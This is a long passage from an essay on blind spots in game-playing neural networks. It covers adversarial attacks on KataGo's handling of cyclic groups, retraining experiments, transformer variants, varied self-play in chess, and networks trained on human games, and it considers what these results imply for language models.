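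An adversary that had followed KataGo through all nine rounds might have had an unfair advantage, so the researchers also trained two that had never played the intermediate networks. One started from the early version that had not yet discovered rings, but it still ended up attacking them. It was trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the final network, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits. *Iterated adversarial training*, the researchers' page on this experiment, reports that its win rate fell to 4% at 4,096 visits. The other adversary won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. KataGo had become harder to beat when it searched deeply, though deep search did not make it safe against the ninth adversary.

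The adversary that started from the early version also exploited KataGo's usual way of protecting a bamboo joint, a shape in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap. If the opponent plays one of the two points in the gap, the owner plays the other, which normally keeps the stones connected. The adversary got KataGo to build rings containing these joints, surrounded the ring, and then threatened to cut a joint. KataGo made the normal reply when it could have captured one of several exposed enemy stones instead. The reply filled the ring's last liberty, and KataGo lost the whole ring on the next move.

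This experiment makes it hard to blame low frequency alone. In the first section's example, a region that made up 0.05% of the training data was worth learning only if learning it added an error of less than about 0.0005 elsewhere. Games against the adversary supplied about a tenth of KataGo's new training data, which raises that limit more than 200-fold, to about 0.11. Training therefore strongly favored learning about the rings in those games, and KataGo did learn about them, but what it learned didn't carry over well to the next variety.

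Retraining also appears to have reduced KataGo's general strength. The June 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final retrained one at 4,096 visits, though the retrained network was still far stronger than any human.

A supporter of the diagnosis could fairly reply that the experiment was small. The nine rounds added only about 2% to KataGo's total training steps, and they exposed it to nine closely related adversaries, each descended from the last. Producing those adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days, compared with 282 for retraining KataGo. The researchers think a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go engine fully robust. They may be right, but the attacks would have to cover the whole region piece by piece, while a person can learn from a few examples and the rule.

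### Why one ring teaches so little about the next

In response to these results, Wu argued that the particular ring an adversary uses is not very informative, because a great many kinds of fight involve rings and an adversary has no incentive to search for another once it has found one that works.

He lists some ways these fights differ. The ring may have a large eye, a small eye or none. Its connections may be solid or loose. The group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled. The ring may be racing to capture another group, making eyes, or both. The fight may or may not involve a ko (a repeated capture that the rules restrict), points that a player must prepare before filling, or a second ring inside the first. Those seven features give 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 432 combinations, before counting the size of the ring or the liberties of each group. Many details matter, since one extra liberty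 can decide who captures whom.

Fights between ordinary large groups are just as varied, and professionals can study them for a lifetime without mastering them. KataGo handles those fights well because self-play produces them constantly. Wu was surprised by how little of that skill carries over to rings. Most of what matters in an ordinary capturing race also matters in one with a ring, yet the network seems to need separate training on each. When only a few tenths of a percent of games provide training on rings, some combinations will appear rarely or never.

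In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview adapted from a podcast, Wu says the problem is "partly training data" and partly that groups that loop back on themselves are different. KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the research problem unsolved, because some untested combination of a large enough ring and the right details will probably fool it. People can often grasp the idea from a few examples, while networks appear to need examples "across enough permutations".

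The network doesn't generalise from one ring to the next as people do. If it did, a few thousand examples would probably be enough, and the fix would confirm the diagnosis in its simplest form. As it is, "positions with rings" is too broad a category for predicting which positions the network will get right. Training data has to cover much narrower classes, and nobody knows in advance where the boundaries between those classes lie for the network.

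### A network without convolutions

The third experiment changed the network's design to a vision transformer, which divides its input into patches. The researchers used patches of two by two points, so a full-size board becomes 100 patches. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every patch draw on information from every other patch, so information can cross the board in a single layer.

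If the failure required convolutions, this network should have been safe. Wu, who attributed much of the failure to convolutions, had said beforehand that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

The researchers trained a 16-layer transformer on its own self-play games, using much the same method and the same input as KataGo. Training took 563 GPU-days, compared with 21,681 for KataGo by June 2022. They estimate that the transformer plays just below the level of the strongest human ever at 32,768 visits per move, and above that level at 65,536. The transformer reached ninth place on the KGS server, where most of the top players are bots, and won two of three games against professionals.

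The transformer lost the third largely because of a weakness that early versions of KataGo shared. The researchers did not have KataGo's collection of custom positions, so the transformer had trained without them. That is a likely reason for the loss, and if so, it is a little more evidence that blind spots come from gaps in the training data.

The transformer misjudged rings too. The original adversary, which had never played it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, about as often as it had beaten some other convolutional engines without further training. After fine-tuning against the transformer, it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The fine-tuning took 409 GPU-days, less than the transformer's own training, though the total is several times higher including the adversary's earlier training.

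As a control, the researchers trained a convolutional network with similar settings. The adversary fine-tuned against the transformer also beat this network often, so it was not exploiting a weakness peculiar to transformers. The control became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower level of playing strength than the transformer did, which suggests that transformers may be slightly more robust. Both networks became vulnerable early in training, and their vulnerability showed no sign of decreasing as they got better at Go. Their evaluation of rings did not necessarily get worse, since a weak network may lose to the adversary less often because it doesn't play in the way that the trap requires.

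The transformer's adversary also won on 13 by 13 boards, and the researchers built a ring on an 11 by 11 board that the transformer misjudged at 512 visits. These results are evidence against the objection that 16 layers are too few to analyse a large ring. If that were the cause, the transformer should do better on small boards, where rings are smaller. The researchers leave open whether a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would solve the problem.

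The result counts against the narrow version of Wu's theory, in which the neighbour-to-neighbour design of convolutional networks causes the overcounting. A looser version is still possible, because a transformer can also learn to pass totals along a chain step by step, and may do so if that is the easiest method that works on ordinary chains. Nobody has examined the transformer's internals to check whether it does this.

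A network's design may still affect how bad the failure is. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* cites another group's network that combines convolutions with transformer layers. On a set of positions from the original attack, the success rate was about 70% against a similar convolutional network and 24% against the combined one. The combined network learned from recorded games by humans and engines, so its own play did not alter its training data. This makes it easier to credit the improvement to the design than if the network had trained by self-play.

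Much stronger transformers now exist. KataGo's project updates announce its first official release with transformer support on 29 July 2026, and describe the new models as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. The first transformers joined the main training run on 25 August. As of 15 September, the developers thought training problems were still limiting them. The updates for 2025 and 2026 cover playing strength, speed and software, but report no test on cyclic positions. It would be worth testing the new transformers on these positions because, unlike the transformer from 2024, they are not weaker than the convolutional networks of their time.

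### Self-play or deep learning

The researchers draw two conclusions from the transformer's failure. In the introduction, they treat convolutions as ruled out and call self-play "a likely remaining candidate". They reason that an engine whose only opponent is equally strong and chooses moves in the same way may stop exploring and settle on a method of judging groups that fails on rings. In the section on the transformer, however, they write that the shared weakness is "either AlphaZero-style training or deep learning more generally".

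The experiment supports only the second conclusion. The engines that fail are all deep neural networks that learned from self-play, and their training reduces average error over mostly ordinary positions. Finding the same failure in a network without convolutions rules out convolutions as the cause, but it doesn't distinguish between these shared features. That would require a strong engine that learned without self-play.

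If self-play causes the blind spots in Go engines, a language model trained on human text avoids that cause, which is some reason to expect it to have fewer. If the cause is how deep networks generalise, a language model has the same problem, because it is also a deep network trained to reduce an average error, and human text also contains common patterns with rare exceptions. Learning from people might then change where its blind spots lie without reducing their number. The prediction that language models have fewer blind spots could still be true, but the failures of Go engines would not be evidence for it.

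The first two experiments favour a mixture of the two explanations. Self-play accounts for the scarcity of rings in KataGo's training, and adding rings reliably fixed its weakness against the kinds added. But even after the researchers added ring positions and an opponent that attacked rings, KataGo still failed on variations that people find no harder. The way the networks generalise must also be part of the explanation, unless a much larger supply of varied rings would have prevented these failures.

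The researchers suggest trying methods that train an engine against a population of different strategies, which have done well in some other games. If one of these methods produced a Go engine that handled unfamiliar rings, the case against ordinary self-play would be much stronger. That result would not show whether human data would have the same effect, because programs searching for each other's weaknesses may reach positions that people hardly ever play.

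## Chess and small-game engines trained on more varied self-play

The experiments on KataGo added positions and opponents that exposed one known weakness. If narrow self-play data causes blind spots, an engine trained on more varied self-play should also have fewer of them, even if nobody chooses the extra positions with a particular failure in mind. Researchers can test this without human games by starting self-play from positions other than the opening one, or by having the engine play in several styles or against several opponents.

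### Which positions ordinary self-play visits

AlphaZero starts every training game from the opening position. It chooses the first few moves at random, favouring those that the search visited often. After that it plays the most visited move, with only a little noise in the search to vary its games. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, counted the different positions this produces at each stage of a game. In Connect Four, the curve of these counts bends downwards at move ten, where the random choices stop.

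Go-Exploit, an alternative to AlphaZero, keeps an archive of positions and starts many of its games from them. Some versions store positions from earlier games, and others store positions that the search examined, whether or not they came up in play. In both Connect Four and Go on a 9 by 9 board, every version visited more different positions than AlphaZero overall, with fewer near the start of the game and many more later on.

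Go-Exploit's networks also evaluated positions more accurately. In 9 by 9 Go, the value output's average squared error was 0.293 for AlphaZero and between 0.214 and 0.241 for the versions of Go-Exploit. This is consistent with narrow self-play data causing blind spots, but variety may not explain all of the improvement. Games that start in the middle are shorter, so Go-Exploit finished about twice as many in the same amount of training, and each finished game gives the network another independent result to learn from.

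This error is also an imperfect way to find blind spots because it compares the network's estimate with the result of a self-play game, which can be wrong when both sides share a mistake. Kong and colleagues found such results when they had fully trained engines play Connect Four against themselves and checked the games with a perfect solver. In 117 of the 814 positions (14%) where the player to move would have lost against correct play, that player went on to win. A training game that ended this way would give the network the wrong target.

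Go-Exploit therefore judges positions better on average, but the measurements don't show whether it has fewer blind spots. Varied starting positions don't guarantee that it does. KataGo already varies its self-play by sometimes returning to a position from an earlier game and trying a different move, and it still misjudged rings.

### A brick on the board

*Brick Tic-Tac-Toe* (Tan and Motani, 2022) gives a cleaner test in a much smaller game. Players try to get four in a row on a 7 by 7 grid, with a brick blocking one square. The first player can always force a win, wherever the brick is. Tan and Motani trained an AlphaZero-style agent with the brick always on the centre square, D4, then moved the brick one square diagonally, to E5. The opponent was a program with a hand-written evaluation function, which never lost when it moved first.

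As first player, the agent won all 100 games with the brick at D4 but lost all 100 with it at E5, although the winning moves it needed at D4 also work at E5. It still lost every game at E5 when given ten times as much search. Tan and Motani then trained two more agents with the brick on a square chosen at random from a short list.

| Brick squares in training | Wins with brick at E5 | Wins over all 49 squares | Wins over all 49 squares, ten times the search |
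|---|---|---|---|
| D4 | 0% | 28.4% | 74.3% |
| D3, D4 | 100% | 62.4% | 84.7% |
| C3, D3, D4 | 100% | 90.4% | 98.6% |

Adding a second brick square to the training fixed the failure at E5, but the agent still lost 38% of its games over the whole board. The first agent probably failed because the network input that marks the brick's square never changed during that agent's training, so the agent had no way to learn what a brick does. Similarly, KataGo ignored the superko rule because the rule almost never affected the result.

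The third agent's perfect score at E5 is less impressive than it looks because its training data included mirror images of each game, one of which turns a brick at C3 into a brick at E5. Even with these mirror images, its training covered at most nine of the 49 squares, yet it won 90% of its games across all 49. In this game, a little variety in training was enough for the agent to play well from many positions it had never seen.

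### The Penrose positions

Chess engines have trouble with fortresses, positions in which the weaker side has a defence that the stronger side cannot break. The physicist Roger Penrose proposed a famous one to compare human and machine thinking. In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues collected 53 test positions, including Penrose's, variations on it, and other fortresses and blocked positions.

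In one variation, White has a king and five pawns. Black has a king, five pawns, a knight and three bishops, which would normally be an overwhelming advantage. But Black's own pieces hem in the knight and two of the bishops. All three bishops move on light squares, so they can't capture White's pawns, which all stand on dark squares. White can move the king back and forth between two dark squares forever, so the game is a draw. AlphaZero's value output predicted a win for White, though search corrected this to a draw. In Penrose's best-known position, also a draw, the value output predicted a win for White and the search predicted a loss.

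Zahavy and colleagues suspected that such positions had never come up in AlphaZero's self-play. They retrained it with half its games starting from the opening position and half from positions in their puzzle sets. It received no solutions and learned only from the results of its games. A test position counted as solved if the engine's estimate after search was close enough to the correct result.

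| Penrose-set positions added to self-play | Tested on | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 53 | 3.64% |
| All 53 | The same 53 | 96.23% |
| 36 chosen at random | The other 17 | 88.24% |
| All except Penrose's best-known position and its variations | That position and its variations (17) | 11.76% |

The jump from 4% to 96% is strong evidence that AlphaZero had misjudged these fortresses because its training lacked such positions. The new training also used the puzzle positions very heavily. Half of all games started from one of about 70 puzzle positions, so each position started roughly 0.7% of all games. That is about nine times the share that KataGo's developers first gave to all their ring positions combined.

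The last two rows show how well the engine solved positions it had not trained on. When the researchers split the set at random, the engine had usually trained on a close variation of each test position, and it solved 15 of 17. When they kept a whole family of related positions out of training, it solved two of 17. AlphaZero without any added positions solved about two in the full set, so the engine may have learned nothing about this family from training on the 36 other positions.

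Reaching the right position in training was not always enough, because an engine can visit a position many times and still misjudge it if it never tries the right move there. A second set of puzzles required the engine to find a long sequence of correct moves. Starting games from those puzzles raised the score from 12% to 76%. The score reached 94% only after the researchers also started games from the middle of the solutions and made the engine's choice of moves more random.

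An engine can also misjudge fortresses without having trained on self-play. Zahavy and colleagues tested Stockfish 8, a chess engine with a hand-written evaluation function and no self-play data. With 20 minutes per position, it solved 32% of the Penrose set, compared with 45% for a larger training run of AlphaZero. Both engines rely on looking ahead a limited number of moves, which makes it hard to establish that the stronger side can never make progress. The positions missing from self-play therefore explain why AlphaZero didn't learn to recognise fortresses, but not why fortresses are hard for engines in general.

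### A team of different players

The main experiment by Zahavy and colleagues varied the players instead of the starting positions. They trained ten players in a single network, with an extra input to say which player was moving. One trained only to win. The other nine also received a reward for placing their pieces differently from the teammate whose play was most similar:

r = (1 − (d/ℓ)³) φ · (ψ − ψ′)

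Here φ describes the board after a move, ψ is the player's average board over its games, and ψ′ is the average board of that nearest teammate. The distance between the two averages is d, and ℓ is the target distance. The reward pushes the players apart when d is below ℓ and pulls them back together when d is above ℓ. It is zero when d equals ℓ, so a player can then concentrate on winning. The team played as many training games in total as ordinary AlphaZero, and none of those games started from a puzzle.

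The players developed different habits, such as castling at different times and choosing different openings. The researchers then gave AlphaZero and each member of the team 100 million search simulations per puzzle. A fixed rule used the search results to select one player, whose answer appears in the table as the team's own choice.

| Puzzle set | AlphaZero | Team's own choice | At least one player right |
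|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose set | 45.3% | 49.7% | 54.7% |
| Multi-move puzzles | 30.0% | 42.2% | 53.3% |
| Positions that chess enthusiasts found hard for engines | 66.0% | 77.6% | 84.2% |
| Hard puzzles from the website Lichess | 93.7% | 97.8% | 98.6% |

The last column overstates the team's ability, because it counts a puzzle as solved if any of ten attempts is right, and somebody still has to know which one that is. The researchers checked for this on the Lichess puzzles, using a team from a training run that used less compute. Several different players solved more puzzles than the best player did when it repeated its search the same number of times, so some of the benefit came from variety. The Penrose set is a worse test of this, since the task is mostly to judge whether a position is a win, a draw or a loss, and ten differing guesses can easily include the right one.

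On the Penrose set, the team's own choice was right in only two or three more positions than AlphaZero's, a gain of about four percentage points. Starting games in the positions themselves gained more than 90 points, but the two gains are not directly comparable because ordinary AlphaZero scored very differently in the two experiments. With the same small training configuration, it solved 4% of the set in the starting-position experiment and 41% in the team experiment. Even so, the added starting positions left almost nothing unsolved, while all ten varied players together missed 45% of the set.

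The researchers also compared six ways of matching players in training, from pure self-play to methods that pick opponents based on earlier results. None produced players that were clearly better at solving puzzles. The researchers suggest that selective matching may add little to ordinary self-play in chess, because a player that beats a strong opponent usually beats weaker ones too.

Varied players did help with ordinary chess. With the best player chosen for each opening, the team of players scored 57% against AlphaZero, a lead of about 50 points on the Elo rating scale. This gain in strength is little evidence about blind spots, though.

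### New attacks on agents trained against a population

An opponent trained to find an agent's weaknesses is a harder test than solving puzzles. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, used such opponents in two small computer games. They first trained an agent against a population of opponents that differed only in their random starting weights, with the agent and its opponents taking turns to learn. They then froze the agent and trained new adversaries against it, as in the attack on KataGo.

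In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. An adversary needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to beat an agent trained by self-play, and almost twice as many to beat one trained with 80 opponents. But adversaries that kept training eventually beat the population-trained agents, while their average results against the self-play agents got worse. Some of the self-play agents were very hard to beat and others were easy. Training with 80 opponents also took 81 times as much computing power as self-play for the same number of training steps by the agent.

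The other game, Simple Push, gave a clearer result. One player knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the other has to work it out from the first player's behaviour. The attack on self-play agents succeeded only after the researchers added a message channel, which a perfect player would ignore. Training against a population of opponents made the agents much harder to exploit, and two opponents worked as well as 16.

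These results partly support the diagnosis. More varied opponents made a first successful attack harder in both games, but in Laser Tag they didn't make the agents safer against a patient attacker. The agents are also far from superhuman chess or Go engines. They play without search, and nobody compared them with people, so some of their failures may come from general weakness rather than blind spots.

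### Looking for misjudged positions

If general variety is an inefficient way to reach the positions that matter, an engine could seek out its own mistakes. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) does this by changing the search. After a set number of visits to a position where the opponent is to move, the search stops updating its prediction of the opponent's reply and samples replies from that prediction. This in effect assumes that the opponent searches only briefly, so the engine steers towards positions that look fine to such an opponent but are actually bad. In one example, the network rated a position as even when deeper search put it at −0.82 for White, on a scale where −1 is a certain loss.

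Joshi measured playing strength and the mix of wins, draws and losses. In a 100-game match, the new search was 70 Elo points stronger than ordinary search, with both using settings suited to generating training games. From a quick look through the games, Joshi estimates that interesting positions were 20 to 30 times more common. Joshi suggests that training on such games could make engines harder to attack, but does not report training a network on them.

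The method finds positions that a short search gets wrong and a longer one gets right, so it doesn't steer self-play toward positions where both searches make the same mistake. This limit matters for rings because KataGo still chose a losing move in some ring positions after a billion visits, and the longer searches in Joshi's self-play used 1,000.

Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, compare the engine's judgement with results instead. For a position at move t of a game that ends at move T with result z, they define regret as

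R = (1 / (T − t)) · Σ (V − z)²

where the sum runs over the positions from move t to the end and V is the search's estimate for the move it chose in each. Regret is high when the engine was badly wrong for a long time. The engine keeps a small store of high-regret positions and starts half of its games from them. In terms of the sum of frequency times error from the first section, this raises the frequency of positions where the error is large.

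Most of the tests again measure strength. Across 9 by 9 Go, Othello and the board game Hex, the method finished on average 77 Elo points ahead of AlphaZero and 89 ahead of Go-Exploit. A more informative comparison started with a strong 9 by 9 Go network that won 69.3% of its games against a KataGo network of the same depth. Further training with regret raised this to 78.2%, compared with 70.2% for ordinary self-play and 69.2% for Go-Exploit. The gain came from covering the network's remaining mistakes. A strong engine already plays most of the positions in a broad archive well, so choosing among them at random adds little.

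Tsai and colleagues come closest to testing a blind spot with a Go position that White can win only by creating a seki, a standoff in which whoever moves first loses their stones. The engine's win rate from this position rose from 47% to over 90% within a few rounds of training. In a second position with the same structure, it rose from 47% to 85%. The improvement carried over to a similar position, but the test used only one pair of positions and had no comparison engine that trained in the ordinary way for as long.

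Regret can also miss errors that both copies share, because a wrong estimate that matches a wrong result produces no regret. But the method could help with errors that self-play exposes occasionally, so it would be worth trying on KataGo. If one game in many thousands ended with the surprise capture of a ring, that game would barely affect ordinary training, whereas this method could return to the position repeatedly.

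### How far the gains carry over

The brick agents coped with most squares after training on a few, while AlphaZero learned almost nothing about one family of fortresses from 36 other positions, probably because bricks vary less than fortresses. A brick does the same thing on every square, so two or three examples reveal most of its behavior. In every fortress neither side can make progress, but the reason differs between structures. Rings in Go look more like fortresses in this respect, which fits Wu's observation that KataGo seems to need separate training on each kind.

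These results support a narrow form of the diagnosis. An engine can fail in certain positions because self-play never reached them, and it can learn to handle those positions, and others much like them, once its games start there. The results give much less support to the idea that more varied self-play removes blind spots in general. Varied players solved only a few more of the Penrose positions, and training against many opponents had mixed results. None of the board-game experiments trained an adversary against the improved engine, so they could have missed blind spots that their test positions did not cover.

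## Engines trained on human games

Self-play produces only games between engines, however varied those games are. Engines trained on human games offer the closest available comparison for testing the prediction, because the game is the same but the data come from people. A training set contains positions and targets, which are the moves, results or evaluations that the network learns to predict. People can supply both, or only the positions, with an engine supplying the targets.

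### AlphaGo's fourth game

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 started with human games, from which its policy output learned to predict strong players' moves. DeepMind then improved the system through self-play, which also supplied the games that trained its value output.

AlphaGo won the first three games of the match. At move 78 of the fourth, Lee placed a stone in the middle of the board, a move that Google gave a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said the value output "was around 70% at move 79 and then dived on move 87" (WGBH, 2016). AlphaGo was in trouble for eight moves before its value output fell, and it lost the game.

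Human training may have contributed to this mistake, because a policy first trained on human games will rate moves that people rarely play as unlikely, and the search then neglects them. But this is a single position that also surprised the expert commentators, so it isn't a blind spot like KataGo's trouble with rings. It also doesn't show which kind of data was responsible, since AlphaGo had learned from both human games and self-play. It shows only that starting from human games did not protect AlphaGo from a serious misjudgement.

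DeepMind soon stopped relying on human games. *New version of AlphaGo self-trained and much more efficient* (Okun, 2017) reports a talk in which David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, explained that AlphaGo had become so strong that its own games were the best data available. Later that year, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and beat the 2016 version 100 games to 0. This showed that an engine could become strong without human data, but a match between two engines provides little evidence about the blind spots of either.

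### Human-trained networks and cyclic groups

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) provide a much better test in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They trained two Go networks on the same one million games between people ranked 7 to 9 dan on the Tygem server. The data included no engine games, and neither network played against itself. One network had ten convolutional blocks, and the other had seven convolutional blocks and three transformer blocks. The researchers were testing the network's design, but the pair is just as useful for testing the effects of training on human games.

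Ju and colleagues took 24 openings, each with a ring pattern already on the board, from games played by the original adversary that Wang and colleagues trained. Each network played every opening 30 times against that adversary. The researchers also added an output that predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, and compared its predictions for the ring with the true result.

| Measure | Convolutional network | Network with transformer blocks |
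|---|---|---|
| Wins against four small KataGo networks | 53.6% | 60.9% |
| Average squared error on the ring | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Losses to the adversary | 70.4% | 23.9% |
| Ladders judged correctly | 59.2% | 80.0% |

Ownership runs from −1 for White to 1 for Black, so a network that predicts the wrong owner with complete confidence has a squared error of 4. A network that always predicts 0, meaning undecided, has an error of 1. The convolutional network's error was above 1 in 20 of the 24 games, and above 3.6 in 11 of them. Even the better network's error was above 1 in 11 games.

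So a network that never trained on self-play can still misjudge rings with great confidence and lose to an adversary that had practised only against KataGo. This is strong evidence that self-play is not the only cause of the failure, and it partly answers the question left open by the experiment with a self-play transformer.

The experiment by Ju and colleagues doesn't show whether human games help or hurt, because they did not run a self-play network of the same size and design on the same openings. Their networks' loss rates are not comparable with KataGo's, since KataGo started from an empty board and the adversary had to lure it into building a ring. No one retrained the adversary against the new networks, so 23.9% probably underestimates how often a determined attacker would win. The new networks are only about as strong as some of KataGo's small ones, and general weakness may explain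 a few losses, but it hardly explains most losses to an opponent that plays like a novice. Ju and colleagues guess that training by self-play would make their better network harder to attack, which is the opposite of what the narrow-data explanation predicts.

Rarity could still be part of the cause. Wu estimates that a million human games would contain fewer than 1,000 large rings whose survival is in doubt, and that KataGo may have trained on more than 50 times as many.

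The ladder results point to the network's design. Ju and colleagues froze both networks and trained a small extra output to predict whether the chased stones would escape. The convolutional network got only 59% right, on a set where half the ladders work and an undecided answer counts as wrong. A scarcity of ladders can't explain that score, because the researchers easily collected more than 1.6 million from human games.

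The players in these games could presumably read most of the rings that came up, but game records don't include their reasoning. Human text sometimes explains the rule, so the result is stronger evidence against human games as a remedy than against human text.

### The missing test of KataGo's Human SL network

KataGo has a much more varied human-trained network, Human SL, released in July 2024. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, it learned from a large number of human games to predict the moves of players of different ranks and periods, and the user chooses which rank it predicts. SL stands for supervised learning, which means training on recorded examples.

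Hsueh and Ikeda (2024), in *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, tested KataGo HumanSL on 1,000 games at each rank from 18 kyu to 9 dan. Its first choice matched the human move 40% of the time at 16 kyu and 56% at 9 dan. One fault was that it played farther from the opponent's last move than people do, especially at low ranks.

Nobody appears to have published a test of Human SL on cyclic groups, though one would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give Human SL and a self-play KataGo network of the same design the same ring positions, each paired with an edited copy in which the ring doesn't close, and compare both networks' value and ownership outputs with the correct results. A network that evaluates the edited copies well but the rings badly has the blind spot, while one that evaluates both badly is just weak. The self-play network would have to come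 from a training run without the ring positions that KataGo's developers began adding in December 2022, or it would have an unfair advantage.

The second part of the test would train a new adversary against each network, with equal computing power and equal search for the victims. Otherwise Human SL might look safe only because the existing adversaries were trained to beat other networks. Because Human SL takes rank as an input, the test could also show whether it evaluates rings more accurately when set to imitate a 9 dan than when set to imitate a beginner.

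### Human positions with an engine's evaluations

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind built the dataset for *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) from about 530 million chess positions in 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. They used the engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. A position has about 30 legal moves, so the data also cover many blunders that nobody in those games made.

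A transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict these estimates. It plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without search. On Lichess it reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs.

Ruoss and colleagues describe three weaknesses:

- **Repeated positions.** A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times. The network receives only the current position, so it can't tell when a repetition is coming.
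- **Won games.** When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, the training data record a 100% chance of winning, however long the mate takes. Several moves then look equally good, and the network may wander between plans until it draws or even loses.
- **Tactics.** A chess master who looked through some of its games found occasional tactical mistakes.

The network's input causes the trouble with repetition, and its training target causes most of the trouble in won games. More varied positions would fix neither. The researchers wrote extra code to work around both problems, though the network still can't plan ahead to avoid a forced repetition. They suggest that programs may punish the network's tactical mistakes more severely than people do, which could explain part of the gap between the two ratings. People also tend to resign lost games, so the network doesn't have to finish them, and the ratings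 of people and programs may not be on quite the same scale.

Using an engine for the targets avoids copying human mistakes, but the network will learn the engine's mistakes instead. Stockfish 8 misjudged most of the fortresses in the Penrose set even with 20 minutes per position. Stockfish 16 is newer, but it had only 50 milliseconds per move here. Wherever it still evaluates a fortress as a win, the network learns the same error, regardless of who played the game.

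### Positions left out of the training data

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, used the same dataset to test how a model handles kinds of position absent from its training data. They removed every position that can arise only after a pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens or two white bishops on squares of the same colour. These made up 0.43% of the data. The researchers then trained a transformer of the same size to predict Stockfish's best move, and tested it on the missing kinds of position and on some stranger ones.

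| Test positions | Legal moves | Same as Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Three to 15 knights and two to four rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

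The network had learned the rules of movement well enough to apply them to boards unlike any in its training. On the kinds of puzzles removed from its training data, it made only four illegal moves in 1,000, all with pieces that had to stay put to protect the king.

Its judgement is harder to assess. The fall from 56% to about 30% may overstate the decline, because a player with an extra queen may have several winning moves and the test counts only one as correct. Chess960 openings also offer many reasonable moves. The puzzles avoid this problem because they have only one good move at each step, and the score on them fell by less than three percentage points. The engine clearly failed on the boards full of knights, but these are so artificial that the result is weak evidence about ordinary chess.

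Results in whole games were similar. In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six in standard chess, fifth in Chess960 and last in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. On Lichess, however, it did about as well at Chess960 as at standard chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest this is because people also can't use their memorised openings when the pieces are shuffled, whereas Stockfish searches the same way from any position.

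These results show partial transfer from familiar positions to missing ones, as in the experiment with a brick on a tic-tac-toe board. They don't establish a blind spot, because the network, with a Lichess rating of 1550, is about as strong as an average player on the site. Mészáros and colleagues also did not report training a second copy of the network with the removed positions included, which would show how much of the fall came from removing them.

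### Networks that copy human moves

Maia and Allie are chess networks trained to predict human moves. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes the aim of Maia-2 as matching human play at a given level, including mistakes. Both networks' developers therefore measure success mostly by how often the network's first choice matches the person's move.

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes the first Allie, which was trained on 91 million fast games from Lichess. With some search added, it played at about the level of opponents rated 2500. The researchers also tested it on unfamiliar positions, taken from games in which both sides moved at random. Its first choice of move was legal 99.9% of the time overall, but only 96.6% of the time when its king was in check. In human games, its first choice was always legal, even in check. So Allie had learned the rule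 about check well enough for positions that people reach, but not for every position.

Allie began with the weights of GPT-2, a language model trained on web text, so it had some broad pretraining before it learned chess. Zhang and colleagues didn't test Allie on random games against a copy that didn't start from GPT-2's weights. That comparison would be a small but direct test of the prediction.

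In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained Maia-3 on blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes. They sampled the games so that every skill level had equal weight, and discarded the rest of a game once either player had fewer than 30 seconds left. Maia-3 predicts 57.1% of human moves on a standard test set that also leaves out such time scrambles.

Maia-3 does worse when players are short of time. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) tests this with a network of the same size that receives the players' clock times. On 1.49 million positions, the paper reports that this network leads Maia-3 by 1.34 percentage points overall and by 4.92 points in severe time trouble.

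Maia-3's developers had removed exactly those situations from its training data, which could explain this, but Maia-3 also receives no information about the clock. When the researchers shuffled the clock times given to their own network, it lost 4.3 of its 4.9 points of advantage. This suggests that the missing input matters more than the missing positions, although shuffling may exaggerate the effect, since a network that relies on the clock will do badly when the clock is wrong.

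Allie 2.0, with 5.6 billion parameters, is currently the best of these models at predicting moves. Marcus (2026), in *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, compared it with Maia-3 and with his own rival program on games from September 2026. On blitz positions without time scrambles, all three predicted 57% to 58% of moves. Allie 2.0 led on positions from all kinds of games, and Maia-3 fell furthest behind in very fast games and in the last seconds on the clock. In whole games, Maia-3 was too strong at low ratings, and Allie 2.0's strength deviated from its target at both low and high ratings.

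None of these measurements tests for blind spots. A model that copies a common human blunder is marked correct on move prediction. Finding its blind spots would require comparing its moves and value output with the correct ones, especially in positions where engines and people disagree.

### Variety against quality

The case for training on human games is that people reach positions that strong engines avoid. Beginners leave pieces undefended, attack too early and play on in lost positions. A network trained on such games learns about situations that hardly ever arise when a strong engine plays itself. In a related warning, the KataGo project says that a small network apparently tuned to beat superhuman opponents may be fragile and play badly when it is behind or in unfamiliar situations.

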